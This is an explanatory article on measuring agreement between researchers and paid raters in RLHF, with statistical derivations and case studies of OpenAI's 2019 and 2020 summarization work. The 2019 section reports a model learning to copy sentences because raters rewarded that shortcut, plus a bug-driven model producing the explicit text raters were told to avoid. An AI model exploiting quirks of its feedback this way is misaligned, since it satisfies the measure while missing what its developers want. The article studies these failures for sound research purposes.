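# Researcher–Rater Agreement as a Check on Human Feedback for AI Training

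## How researchers use their own labels to check paid raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. The developer pays raters to compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they think is best, then trains the model to produce more outputs like the ones they picked. Some developers check the raters by having members of the research team label a sample of the same comparisons and counting how often a researcher and a rater made the same choice.

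The researcher–rater agreement rate is the share of cases in which a paid rater and a researcher make the same choice. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has reported it as evidence of the quality of its data and has used it to help decide which raters to hire. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured it in 2022 but did not use it to screen raters. The rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because 75% may be excellent or poor depending on how often two researchers agree with each other. It also treats the researchers' choices as the standard, although researchers can be wrong too.

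### From comparisons to a trained model

Nobody can write a formula that returns a high number for a good answer and a low number for a bad one. Nathan Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference data as the proxy that developers use instead. The intuition is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In some early work, raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each mark to a plain choice before training. Such a choice records only that the rater preferred one output to the other, and both may be bad.

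The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number as a score. If outputs A and B score a and b, the usual formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, so the reward model reproduces the raters' habits along with their good judgement. For example, if raters pick the longer of two otherwise similar answers seven times in ten, the longer answer ends up about 0.85 ahead, which corresponds to 70%.

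In the last stage, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores every answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. People don't read most of these answers, so a small but consistent habit among the raters can grow as the language model moves towards whatever earns a high score.

Researchers hire raters because they repeatedly need far more comparisons than they could label themselves. Outputs from the current family of models make the best training data, so a dataset loses value as the models change. Lambert describes budgets of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars and a typical contract of about six weeks. A vendor supplies the raters, agrees on detailed written instructions with the buyer, and delivers the data in weekly batches. The buyer may throw out much of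 the data in the early batches. Developers now also use AI models to make some of these choices, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. A research team cannot label a whole dataset at this volume and pace, but it can label a few hundred comparisons and check whether the raters made the same choices.

### Researchers, raters and users

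Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to summarize a letter from the landlord. One summary is warm and fluent but gives the wrong deadline, and the other is curt but gives the right one. A rater with only a few minutes per item may well prefer the fluent summary, while a researcher who reads the letter prefers the curt one. The tenant needs the right date but may also have wanted something neither summary contains, such as advice on whether to reply. The agreement rate compares only the rater's judgement with the researcher's, so the developer would have to collect the tenant's judgement separately.

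The researcher's label stands in for what the developer wants, but "developer intent" could mean several things. It could be whatever one researcher chooses on a given comparison, in which case the researcher cannot be wrong and every mismatch counts against the rater. It could be the view the team would settle on after discussing the case. A single researcher's label is then a noisy estimate of that view, and when two researchers choose differently, at least one of them has missed it. Or it could be a written policy, such as one that ranks factual accuracy above style. The whole team can then agree on a label and still be wrong, for example because nobody checked the facts.

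The agreement rate is the same under all three readings because it depends only on individual labels, but what it is evidence for differs considerably between them. From here on, "target" means the standard of quality that the labels ought to express, under any of these readings.

Not every developer wants raters to reproduce its own view. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes extension, evidence and authority as roles that raters can play, and counts Anthropic's 2022 work under evidence because the company mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A mismatch with the researchers is a fault if raters are an extension of the research team, but it might be especially useful if their choices are evidence about what is helpful.

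### Agreement beyond chance

Let P be the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people make the same choice. Two people who flip coins agree on half of all two-way comparisons, so 50% is the floor and a rate of 60% is less impressive than it looks. With K options to choose from, random choice gives agreement of 1/K. Chance-corrected agreement rescales P so that random choice gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1:

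k = (P − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

With two options, agreement corrected for chance is 2P − 1, where P is the raw agreement rate, so 75% becomes 0.5 and 60% becomes 0.2. If raters can also declare a tie, the number of options, K, is 3, and 60% becomes 0.4.

The 1/K baseline assumes that a person choosing at random would pick each option equally often. That suits preference comparisons in which the software shows the two outputs in random order, because neither position then holds better outputs than the other. It suits rare labels much less well. Many statisticians instead estimate chance from how often people used each label, and *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) surveys several coefficients of this kind and their assumptions. The choice of coefficient can greatly change the result. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered a yes-or-no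 question, and only 11.8% of the answers were yes. On those answers, Fleiss' kappa was 0.411 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.846. Both correspond to raw agreement of about 88%, for which the 1/K formula gives about 0.76. Chance-corrected figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same baseline.

The check on raters uses three chance-corrected agreement rates. With R for researchers and W for raters (the paid workers), k(R,R) is the agreement between two researchers, k(W,W) between two raters, and k(R,W) between a researcher and a rater. Only k(R,W) compares the two groups, but it means little without the other two, because a group whose members disagree with each other will also disagree with the other group.

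### What a shared target predicts

We can calculate how much researchers and raters should agree if both are trying to do the same thing and make only occasional mistakes. This takes a few lines of algebra, and an example with two options is enough to show it.

If each choice is recorded as +1 for the first output and −1 for the second, the product of two people's numbers for the same pair is +1 when they chose alike and −1 when they did not. The average of this product over many pairs is P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1, which is k, the chance-corrected agreement.

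On any given pair, let u be the average number among all researchers and v the average among all raters. A u close to +1 means that nearly every researcher would pick the first output, and a u of 0 means that they split evenly. Now draw two people at random and let them choose without consulting each other. The expected product of their choices is the product of their groups' averages. Averaging over all pairs gives:

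k(R,R) = average of u²

k(W,W) = average of v²

k(R,W) = average of u × v

Suppose next that both groups aim at the same target. On each pair one output is better by that target. Call it t, again +1 or −1. Each researcher picks the better output with probability (1 + a)/2 and each rater with probability (1 + b)/2, where a and b lie between 0 (guessing) and 1 (never wrong) and stay the same from pair to pair. Then u = a × t and v = b × t. Since t² is always 1, k(R,R) is a², k(W,W) is b² and k(R,W) is a × b. That gives the central formula:

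k(R,W) = √( k(R,R) × k(W,W) )

The result is the same with more than two options if wrong choices are spread evenly across the remaining options. The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the agreement within each group, which can be measured without knowing which output was actually better.

Dividing the observed k(R,W) by this expected value gives noise-corrected agreement. For independent labels on the same items, this ratio cannot exceed 1 however the two groups choose, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. To see why, let A be the average of u² and B the average of v². The average of (u/√A − v/√B)² equals 2 minus twice the ratio, and it cannot be negative. The ratio equals 1 only if v is the same positive multiple of u on every pair.

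That last condition requires both groups to find the same pairs hard, as well as to share a target. Suppose researchers are always right on half of the pairs and guess on the rest, while raters guess on the first half and are always right on the second. The two groups share a target and each has a k of 0.5 internally, yet k(R,W) is 0. Real cases will be milder, but machine-learning specialists and raters with other backgrounds probably do differ in which questions they find easy. A low ratio is therefore a reason to look for a difference in targets, but it does not establish one.

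The researchers also need to label independently. If they discuss the hard cases first, k(R,R) rises while their agreement with the raters may not, so the ratio can fall for reasons unrelated to the raters.

### Spearman's correction and its descendants

Charles Spearman, then a graduate student in psychology, published the idea in 1904 in a paper on measuring association. *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014) credits that paper with introducing both the notion of reliability and the correction for unreliability. Spearman explained that error in two sets of measurements makes the correlation between them look weaker than the correlation between the things measured, and he described the true relation as "attenuated". His remedy was to take at least two independent series of measurements of each quantity, calculate how well the repeats correlate for each, and divide the observed correlation by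 the geometric mean of those two correlations.

Del Giudice's *Disattenuation magic* (2024) gives the modern form of the correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that comes from true differences. Random errors shrink the correlation because they increase the spread of each set of measurements but, on average, don't change the covariance between the sets. When the two sets are researchers' labels and raters' labels, this is the formula derived above. If people pick each position half the time, the chance-corrected agreement of two-way choices is a correlation.

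The assumption of independent error drew objections early on. Spearman (1910) reported that his critics now accepted the formula for truly "accidental" errors, partly because of a simpler proof by the statistician Udny Yule. They still argued that a second measurement in psychology may not measure the same thing as the first, because practice and fatigue have changed the person in between. The same objection applies to a rater who has judged several hundred comparisons since the first one.

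Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, applied the correction to data labelling. They tested it on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by separate pools of raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. They defined a coefficient for agreement between two pools and divided it by the geometric mean of the agreement within each pool. They proposed this by analogy with Spearman and did not prove it, but across 31 labels the result correlated at 0.99 with Spearman's own correction. Their coefficient estimates chance agreement from the labels people used, whereas the k above uses 1/K. The two chance estimates are equal in two-way comparisons where people pick each position equally often.

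Their data also show why all three rates are necessary. For "awe", agreement between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but agreement inside each city was only about 0.12. The ratio of between-city to within-city agreement was therefore 0.69, which means most of the apparent conflict was noise. For "contentment", raters in Mexico City agreed with one another at 0.45 and raters in Kuala Lumpur at 0.64, respectable figures for such a task, but agreement between the cities was slightly below zero. Each pool had a consistent idea of what contentment looks like, but the two ideas were unrelated. High agreement within a pool therefore does not guarantee that its raters agree with anyone outside it.

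Wong and colleagues also described how a developer can check a crowd's labels by having a trusted source, such as "the experimenters themselves", relabel a random part of the data with at least two labels per item. If the ratio is high, they write, the crowd is working as an extension of the trusted annotators. They present this as an alternative to scoring people against a correct answer, which they consider unrealistic for many subjective tasks. Later work used the between-group coefficient to study differences between groups of raters. *GRASP* (2023) used it to compare rater groups, and *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) divided agreement within a group by agreement across groups, so a value above 1 means that a group's members agree with each other more than with other groups.

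### An invented example

Suppose two researchers make the same choice on 80% of two-way comparisons and two raters do so on 70%. Corrected for chance, these rates become 0.6 and 0.4. If both groups are trying to apply the same standard and make independent errors, the expected chance-corrected agreement between a researcher and a rater is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, which is a raw rate of about 74%. An 80% match with the researchers is therefore too much to expect, even from faithful raters.

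If the observed rate is 60%, the chance-corrected rate is 0.2, and dividing that by 0.49 gives about 0.41. If the groups favour the same output on some pairs and opposite outputs on others, and each group's preferences are as firm as before, a ratio of 0.41 means that they favour opposite outputs on about 30% of the pairs.

The developer could not have learned this from the 60% rate alone. Careless raters who share the researchers' target produce the same 60% if they agree with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. More labels will help if the raters are careless, because their errors average out, but if the raters have a different target, the reward model will only learn that target more precisely. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* summarizes a similar point from an earlier paper by Paul Muchinsky, that the correction helps to tell a relation weakened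 by measurement error from one that is really absent but does not improve the measurements. Raters with a ratio of 1 may still be too noisy to be worth their pay.

The ratio is unreliable in small samples. With one researcher and one rater on each of 100 comparisons, the standard error of a 60% rate is about five percentage points. That is 0.1 in k and 0.2 in the ratio, without counting the uncertainty in the other two rates. The same problem is well known in psychology. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72 when the true correlation was 0.80. An estimate from a few dozen pairs can exceed 1 even though the true ratio cannot.

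### Errors that both groups share

Unlike the mistakes discussed so far, a shared error is one that raters and researchers both make, so it does not lower their agreement.

In the same example, researchers agree with each other 80% of the time and raters agree with each other 70% of the time. Under the formula's assumptions, a researcher picks the better output 89% of the time and a rater 82% of the time. If both groups instead favour the same false answer on a fifth of the pairs, as firmly as they favour the true answer elsewhere, u and v both change sign on those pairs. Their product u × v therefore stays the same, and so do u² and v².

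| | Both groups favour the right answer on every pair | Both groups favour the same false answer on a fifth of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher–researcher agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Rater–rater agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Researcher–rater agreement | 74% | 74% |
| Ratio of observed to expected | 1 | 1 |
| Researchers pick the right answer | 89% | 73% |
| Raters pick the right answer | 82% | 69% |

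The groups in the right-hand column are much worse judges, but none of the agreement figures differ. If the observed agreement between the groups is 60%, reversing both groups' choices on the same pairs still leaves it at 60% and the ratio at 0.41. Adding raters would not help either, because a majority vote among a thousand of them would choose the false answer on that fifth of the pairs almost every time. A reward model that fits their choices well will score the false answer higher on those pairs.

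Errors of this kind are plausible because researchers may well bring some of the same habits to the comparisons as raters do. Lambert lists several biases in preference data, including a preference for longer answers, undue weight on how an answer begins, and a preference for answers that flatter the reader's stated beliefs. He observes that many such biases come from people in general and fall outside the criteria that developers think to write down.

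*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned systematically in one direction, whereas the formula assumes that inconsistency is random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Whether researchers lean the same way is a separate question, and it affects the agreement rate. If only the raters lean, the ratio tends to fall and the check can catch the problem, but it may not if the researchers lean the same way.

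Shared error can even raise agreement. Spearman's formula holds for uncorrelated errors, and *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that other kinds of error can inflate a correlation as well as deflate it. If a fifth of the pairs given to the invented groups are so hard that everyone guesses, researchers and raters agree about 70% of the time, and researchers pick the right answer 81% of the time. If the false answer in each hard pair instead has a feature that appeals to both groups, such as a confident tone, and that feature sways them as strongly as the truth does on the other pairs, agreement rises to 74% and the researchers' accuracy drops to 73%.

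## OpenAI's 2019 summarizer and the raters who rewarded copying

In 2019 a team at OpenAI used the choices of paid raters to train a language model to summarize text, but the model learned to copy sentences from the text instead. The raters liked the copied summaries far more than summaries that people had written, but the researchers did not. The researchers later measured how often their own choices matched the raters', in one of the earliest published agreement checks on RLHF for language models. But they reported two of the key figures in two incompatible ways, and the conclusion depends on which version is right.

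### How the team collected its labels

Daniel Ziegler and seven colleagues announced the work in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post that accompanied a longer paper. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, on four tasks. In two continuation tasks, the model added a sentence or so to a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical detail. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. On every task, a rater read the text and picked the best of four outputs. About 5,000 of these choices were enough for each continuation task, but the main summarization models used 60,000.

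The team hired raters through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and gave them a few lines of instructions. For the continuation tasks, it also gave them about 50 example comparisons that the researchers had labelled. The Reddit instructions described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad one as including information that was not in the post. The news instructions added that a summary was bad if it contained quotations that did not appear word for word in the article. Nothing in the instructions discouraged copying, and a rater who took them literally had some reason to favour it, because a copied sentence cannot add information or misquote anyone.

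The researchers had first asked raters for scores from 1 to 10. Scores carry more information per answer, but they made it hard to tell good raters from bad ones. Two careful raters could use the scale differently, and scores drifted as the model changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, a rater could also pass the quality filter with a simple strategy. Asking raters to pick the best of four avoids these problems and makes agreement easy to count.

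The team also collected summary labels online, with raters judging the current model's outputs while it was still training. Raters preferred the resulting model about 65% of the time to one trained on the same number of offline labels, which covered only summaries from the original GPT-2. But OpenAI needed each label back within about 30 minutes, which left little time for quality control. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's choices might already have been used to train the reward model, and the researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had ended.

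Scale checked its freelancers mainly against a small group of trusted raters. It taught these raters the task, collected examples on which several of them agreed, mixed the examples into the freelancers' work, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. It only sometimes checked quality against a small number of the researchers' own labels. If the trusted raters had picked up a shortcut, this process would have favoured freelancers who used it too. The test examples also came from the untrained model, so they stopped resembling the real work as training changed the model's outputs, and freelancers could in principle tell the two apart.

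One accident shows how little the raters could report through their choices. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty that keeps the text close to natural language. The instructions for the happy-continuation task told raters never to choose sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce only that. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. The raters could see what was happening, but all they could do was pick the best of four bad continuations. OpenAI later suggested that any rater should be able to halt a training run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can halt the line.

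### Copied summaries and the raters' verdict

The model trained on 60,000 choices copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. It chose fairly well which sentences to copy, reproducing the first three words of 28.3% of all Reddit posts but only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". The researchers could not attribute this to the raters' feedback, because the untrained model also skipped such openings.

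The researchers compared it with the original GPT-2, with a supervised model trained to imitate human-written summaries, and with a combined model trained first on those summaries and then on raters' choices. They also checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, counting a summary as accurate if the source text supported everything in it.

| | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
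|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on raters' choices | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Combined | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries | 1.1% | 3.3% | not checked | not checked |

The models that wrote their own sentences often got the facts wrong, for example by swapping names or merging separate statements.

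For each pair of models, the team drew 1,024 posts or articles, asked three raters to pick the better summary of each, and counted the majority's choice. Raters preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. They preferred them to the combined model's summaries 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news. But a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text did slightly better than the copying model, winning 55% of direct comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

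The models ranked differently on ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The copying model scored worse than the supervised model on both datasets, while the combined model scored best of the three. ROUGE is crude, but it does not depend on the raters' opinions.

The researchers offered two explanations, and both may be partly right. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences, and those sentences were true. Raters had been told to penalize inaccuracy, so they picked the copied sentences, and training made copying more common. If so, the raters roughly followed their instructions, but the instructions were incomplete.

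The researchers blamed haste for the raters' preference for copied text over summaries written by people. Raters want to work quickly, and checking whether a summary copies the text is much faster than checking whether it captures the main point. OpenAI described the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it" and concluded that there was a "mismatch between the notion of quality we wanted our model to learn" and the one the raters applied.

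The evidence that haste explains the raters' choices is indirect, because the researchers did not time the raters or ask them how they chose. The researchers wrote that they themselves found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message, but they published no count of their own choices, and their accuracy check left those summaries out. Some of the Reddit summaries, which users wrote as "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") lines at the end of their own posts, are also poor. One that the researchers printed reads in full "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A careful rater could reasonably prefer three sentences copied from the post. The news summaries are a better test because professionals wrote them, and raters still preferred the copied text 84% of the time.

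### Testing a model on the raters who trained it

Judged by the raters' preferences alone, the summarizer beat human writers, but the researchers called this result worrying and warned about this kind of test in general. The raters who supplied the training data came from the same pool as the raters who judged the final model. A high score therefore shows that the model has learned what these raters pick, but it is weak evidence that their picks reflect what the researchers wanted. Training also rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how the raters work, and those quirks then raise its evaluation score.

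More evaluation data from the same raters would not have helped. With 1,024 comparisons, each decided by a majority of three raters, the measured preference is precise, but it fully reflects the raters' tendency to reward copying. The developer needs a judgement from someone who does not share that tendency.

During the project, the researchers routinely labelled outputs themselves to see how their models were doing, because they knew they would attempt the task honestly. However, they were "epistemically uneasy about reporting these numbers" and left them out of the paper. They do not say why, but people who built a model are not neutral judges of it, since they know what they hope to find and can often recognize its style.

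They made one exception, the accuracy check on 30 texts per dataset. Judging whether a source supports a statement depends much less on taste than judging which of two summaries is better, and readers can repeat the check on the samples in the paper. With so few texts, a score of 26 out of 30 could easily reflect a true rate between about 70% and 95%, but the copying model's lead over the others is too large to be due to chance. The check confirmed that copied summaries are more truthful, so the raters had rewarded a real strength. It could not show whether those summaries were good overall, because accuracy was only one part of what the researchers meant by quality.

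### The agreement figures

The researchers did publish their own choices in one other form, as agreement rates. During data collection, Scale had sent 5% of the queries to five different raters. For two tasks, happy continuations and Reddit summaries, the researchers later drew 100 of these queries and had two of the paper's authors label each one. They used only queries whose four outputs came from the untrained model. The appendix gives these rates, where a match means that two people picked the same output out of four:

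| | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and a rater | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

Even the authors, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, so a rater who matched an author that often would have done as well as another author. The authors thought this low agreement unsurprising, because each output usually had some faults and people had to weigh one kind against another. They wrote that consistent labelling was difficult even for honest raters and for themselves.

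With four options, the chance-corrected agreement from the previous section is (P − 0.25)/0.75. On happy continuations, it is 0.17 between raters, 0.25 between an author and a rater, and 0.49 between authors. If the two groups shared a target and made only independent errors, we would expect √(0.17 × 0.49), or about 0.29, between an author and a rater, which corresponds to a raw rate of 47%. The observed rate was 44%, so the noise-corrected agreement is 0.87. The raters seem to have judged by nearly the same standard as the authors, but with more random error. Under the formula's assumptions, an author picks the best continuation about 78% of the time and a rater about 56% of the time, and a majority vote of several raters would recover much of the difference.

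On the Reddit summaries, the raters agreed with each other more often than on continuations, but they agreed with the authors less often. If both groups had applied the same standard, their expected raw agreement would have been 52%, but it was 38%. The noise-corrected agreement is only 0.47, which suggests that the raters were fairly consistent in applying a different standard from the authors'.

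### Two versions of the same numbers

The paper's main text also reports 38% and 46%, but as the rates at which the authors agreed with the raters, 38% on happy continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries. The appendix reports them as the rates at which raters agreed with each other. The two statements cannot both be right, and the revised version of the paper still contains both. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) repeats the main text's version and presents it as an early sign that raters did not label as researchers wanted.

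The simplest way to reconcile the main text with the appendix is to suppose that someone switched the labels on two rows of the table. Raters would then have agreed with each other 44% of the time on continuations and 38% on summaries. That reverses the conclusion:

| | Expected author–rater rate | Observed author–rater rate | Noise-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, rows as printed | 47% | 44% | 0.87 ± 0.24 |
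| Summaries, rows as printed | 52% | 38% | 0.47 ± 0.19 |
| Continuations, rows switched | 52% | 38% | 0.49 ± 0.10 |
| Summaries, rows switched | 47% | 46% | 0.97 ± 0.22 |

With the rows switched, the raters would have disagreed with the authors about which continuation was happiest but judged summaries by the authors' standard, only with more noise. That would be odd, because the authors complained about the raters' judgement of summaries and not of continuations. It would still be possible, because the agreement check covered only the untrained model's outputs and the complaint was about the trained model's.

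The margins in the last column are rough standard errors, calculated by treating the margins in the appendix as independent standard errors. In both versions, one of the two tasks falls more than two standard errors below the rate that a shared target predicts. So the authors and raters probably did differ somewhere, and it is mostly the task that is uncertain. Even if the printed rows are correct, the data are not strong enough to show that the two tasks differ, since the gap between 0.87 and 0.47 is only about 1.3 standard errors.

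Two details favour the printed table, though neither is conclusive. Five raters and two authors labelled each of the 100 queries, which gives ten rater–rater pairs and ten author–rater pairs per query. If both rates came from those queries alone and used every pair, their margins should be similar, but the row with 38% and 46% has a margin of 2 points and the other row has a margin of 5. The smaller margin makes sense if that row also draws on other queries that five raters answered and no author did, so it probably describes agreement among the raters. The main text is also imprecise about the copying model's accuracy, which it gives as 90% and 95% although the counts of 26 and 29 out of 30 come to 87% and 97%.

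A recount could settle the matter. OpenAI's code repository for the project, *lm-human-preferences*, points to the human labels the team released, although its notes do not mention the agreement rates. If the released files keep the five raters' separate answers, anyone can calculate how often two raters agreed, without needing the authors' labels. A rate near 46% on Reddit summaries would support the table, and one near 38% would support the main text.

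### What the untrained model's outputs could not reveal

If the printed table is right, copying probably explains only part of the 0.47 on summaries. Only 3.7% of the sentences in the untrained model's Reddit summaries were copied. If each summary had two sentences and the copying were spread at random, about a quarter of the queries would have contained a copied sentence. On the other three-quarters, a rater who always picked the copied summary would have had no copied summary to pick. Even if authors and raters had never agreed on the quarter with copying, the overall agreement rate would have fallen by just under 14 points, slightly less than the gap between 52% and 38%.

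The rest of the gap may be chance, or the two groups may have weighed other faults differently. The authors found only 6 of 30 summaries from the untrained model accurate, and at that rate all four summaries would have been inaccurate for about 40% of queries. An author might then pick the one that at least had the right topic, while a rater picked the most fluent one. Both choices would be reasonable, since the instructions didn't say how to choose among inaccurate summaries.

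The shortcut matters most when only some of the four summaries copy. That must have become much more common as the share of sentences the model copied rose from about 4% to 71%, and the raters' choices in that period taught it to copy still more. The agreement check included no queries from that period. A developer could therefore have found excellent agreement on the untrained model's outputs and still trained a model on a habit the researchers disliked. To catch the problem, the researchers would have had to label fresh outputs throughout training, which the online system's 30-minute turnaround made difficult.

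The researchers also wanted raters to describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction, instead of choosing the best of several flawed summaries. Two people may disagree about which fault is the worst, but each will probably accept that the other has found a real fault. OpenAI expected this to raise agreement and make careless raters easier to spot. The new agreement rates could not be compared with those from 2019, though, because accepting that someone has found a fault is easier than independently choosing the same summary. For the next project, the team kept using comparisons and planned to collect them in batches, with enough time between batches to check the raters' work before training on it.

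## OpenAI's 2020 Reddit summaries and the 77% figure

For its next summarizer, OpenAI trained its raters closely and checked them throughout the project. These raters agreed with a researcher 77% of the time, while two researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) presented these rates as evidence that the raters' preferences reflected real differences in quality. The raters had probably learned the researchers' standard, but two groups labelling independently should agree less than 77% of the time.

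The researchers defined the task as producing summaries of Reddit posts that were under 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and as good as possible "according to our judgments". A good summary faithfully conveyed the post to someone who could not read it. The researchers hired raters to judge on their behalf because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. Under this definition, a rater who consistently preferred different summaries from the researchers was wrong, even if most Reddit users would have sided with the rater. The definition does not settle whose judgement counts when two researchers disagree, which they did on about a quarter of the comparisons.

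### Training raters to choose as the researchers would

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and wrote instructions for a larger group. They wrote that a good summary captures the essence of the post, is clear and accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, is concise, and matches the post's style. Qualities earlier in this list counted for more, but the researchers gave no rule for weighing one against another. They told raters they would learn this through practice and feedback, so the raters learned the hardest part of the job from the researchers' own choices.

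The raters came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge. OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, puts their number at about 80. They earned an hourly wage. Each new rater completed a paid training round on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these the labelling website immediately showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, but did not publish either threshold.

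The raters who passed then labelled large batches. Before reading a post, they wrote down what they thought each summary meant, because a reader who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each rater's work came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to measure agreement between raters and to show them where they had disagreed.

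The researchers occasionally labelled comparisons too and measured how often each rater agreed with them. They answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and discussed disagreements with some raters on video calls. They fired the worst performers and kept good raters for the whole project.

The researchers also used their own labels to decide how far to trust each rater's stated confidence. For each rater, they found the confidence level above which they expected the rater's choices to match theirs 80% of the time. A cautious rater might reach 80% with any clear preference, while an overconfident one might reach it only near the ends of the scale. To pick the best of several reward models, they tested the models only on choices above these thresholds. Agreement with the researchers therefore affected both which raters they kept and which reward model they used.

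### Agreement on different sets of summaries

To calculate agreement, the researchers converted each rating on the scale to a simple choice between the two summaries and left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. This removes some of the closest calls, so it probably raises the agreement rates a little.

| Comparisons | Researcher and rater | Two raters | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
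| Pairs from the 1.3B supervised model | 77 ± 2% | 69 ± 2% | 73 ± 4% |
| Training data for the reward model | 73 ± 3% | 72% | not reported |
| Final evaluations | 73 ± 3% | 73 ± 2% | not reported |
| Hardest comparisons | about 65%, for the least proficient raters | not reported | about 65% |
| Easiest comparisons | about 85%, for the most proficient raters | not reported | about 80% |
| Comparisons the researchers had discussed | not reported | not reported | about 95% |

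The 1.3B supervised model (1.3 billion parameters) had learned to imitate summaries by Reddit users, without any training on raters' choices. The researchers took their main figures from its outputs because they had labelled more of those than any others. As in 2019, the best-known agreement rate is therefore for summaries from a model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

Agreement was lower on summaries from models trained with reinforcement learning on raters' choices. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same reinforcement learning model, and the easiest were between a supervised model's summary and the Reddit user's own. Two raters agreed 71 ± 3% of the time on pairs from the supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters, but 60 ± 6% on pairs from the reinforcement learning model of the same size. In the final evaluations, raters compared summaries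 from the reinforcement learning models with those by Reddit users and matched the researchers 73% of the time.

### A rate above the theoretical limit

Researchers and raters agreed 77% of the time, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. Corrected for chance, these rates become 0.54, 0.46 and 0.44. If the two groups shared a target and made independent errors, agreement between them should be √(0.46 × 0.44), or 0.45, which is a raw rate of about 72%. Dividing 0.54 by 0.45 gives a noise-corrected agreement of 1.2, above the limit of 1 for independent labels on the same items. Wong and colleagues point out that chance-corrected agreement between two groups cannot in theory exceed the higher of the two groups' internal rates. Here, 0.54 exceeds both.

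The puzzle gets worse when all three rates come from the same comparisons. The 72% comes from the training data, while the other two rates come from the 1.3B model's pairs. On those pairs, the raters agreed with each other even less, at 68.6%, and the unrounded researcher–rater rate is 77.7%. Using these two figures raises the ratio to about 1.34.

Sampling error explains some of the excess and perhaps all of it. If the published margins are independent standard errors, the ratios of 1.2 and 1.34 have standard errors of about 0.15 and 0.17. The first ratio is well within the range of chance, and the second is about two standard errors above 1. The least certain input is the researchers' agreement with each other, which has a margin of four points. The rule on ties may also contribute, because it excludes every comparison in which a judge was indifferent, so each rate covers a slightly different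 set of pairs.

The training may also have raised the ratio. If raters learn only the standard that the researchers share, the ratio rises no higher than 1. To go higher, raters must learn something from individual researchers that other researchers don't share. Suppose one researcher likes short summaries more than the rest of the team does, writes much of the feedback, and later does much of the relabelling. The raters will pick up that preference and match this researcher more often than colleagues do. The rate would also rise if some of the relabelled comparisons came from the training round, where raters had already seen the researchers' answers. Stiennon and colleagues do not report how many researchers labelled comparisons or whether the relabelled comparisons overlapped with those used in training.

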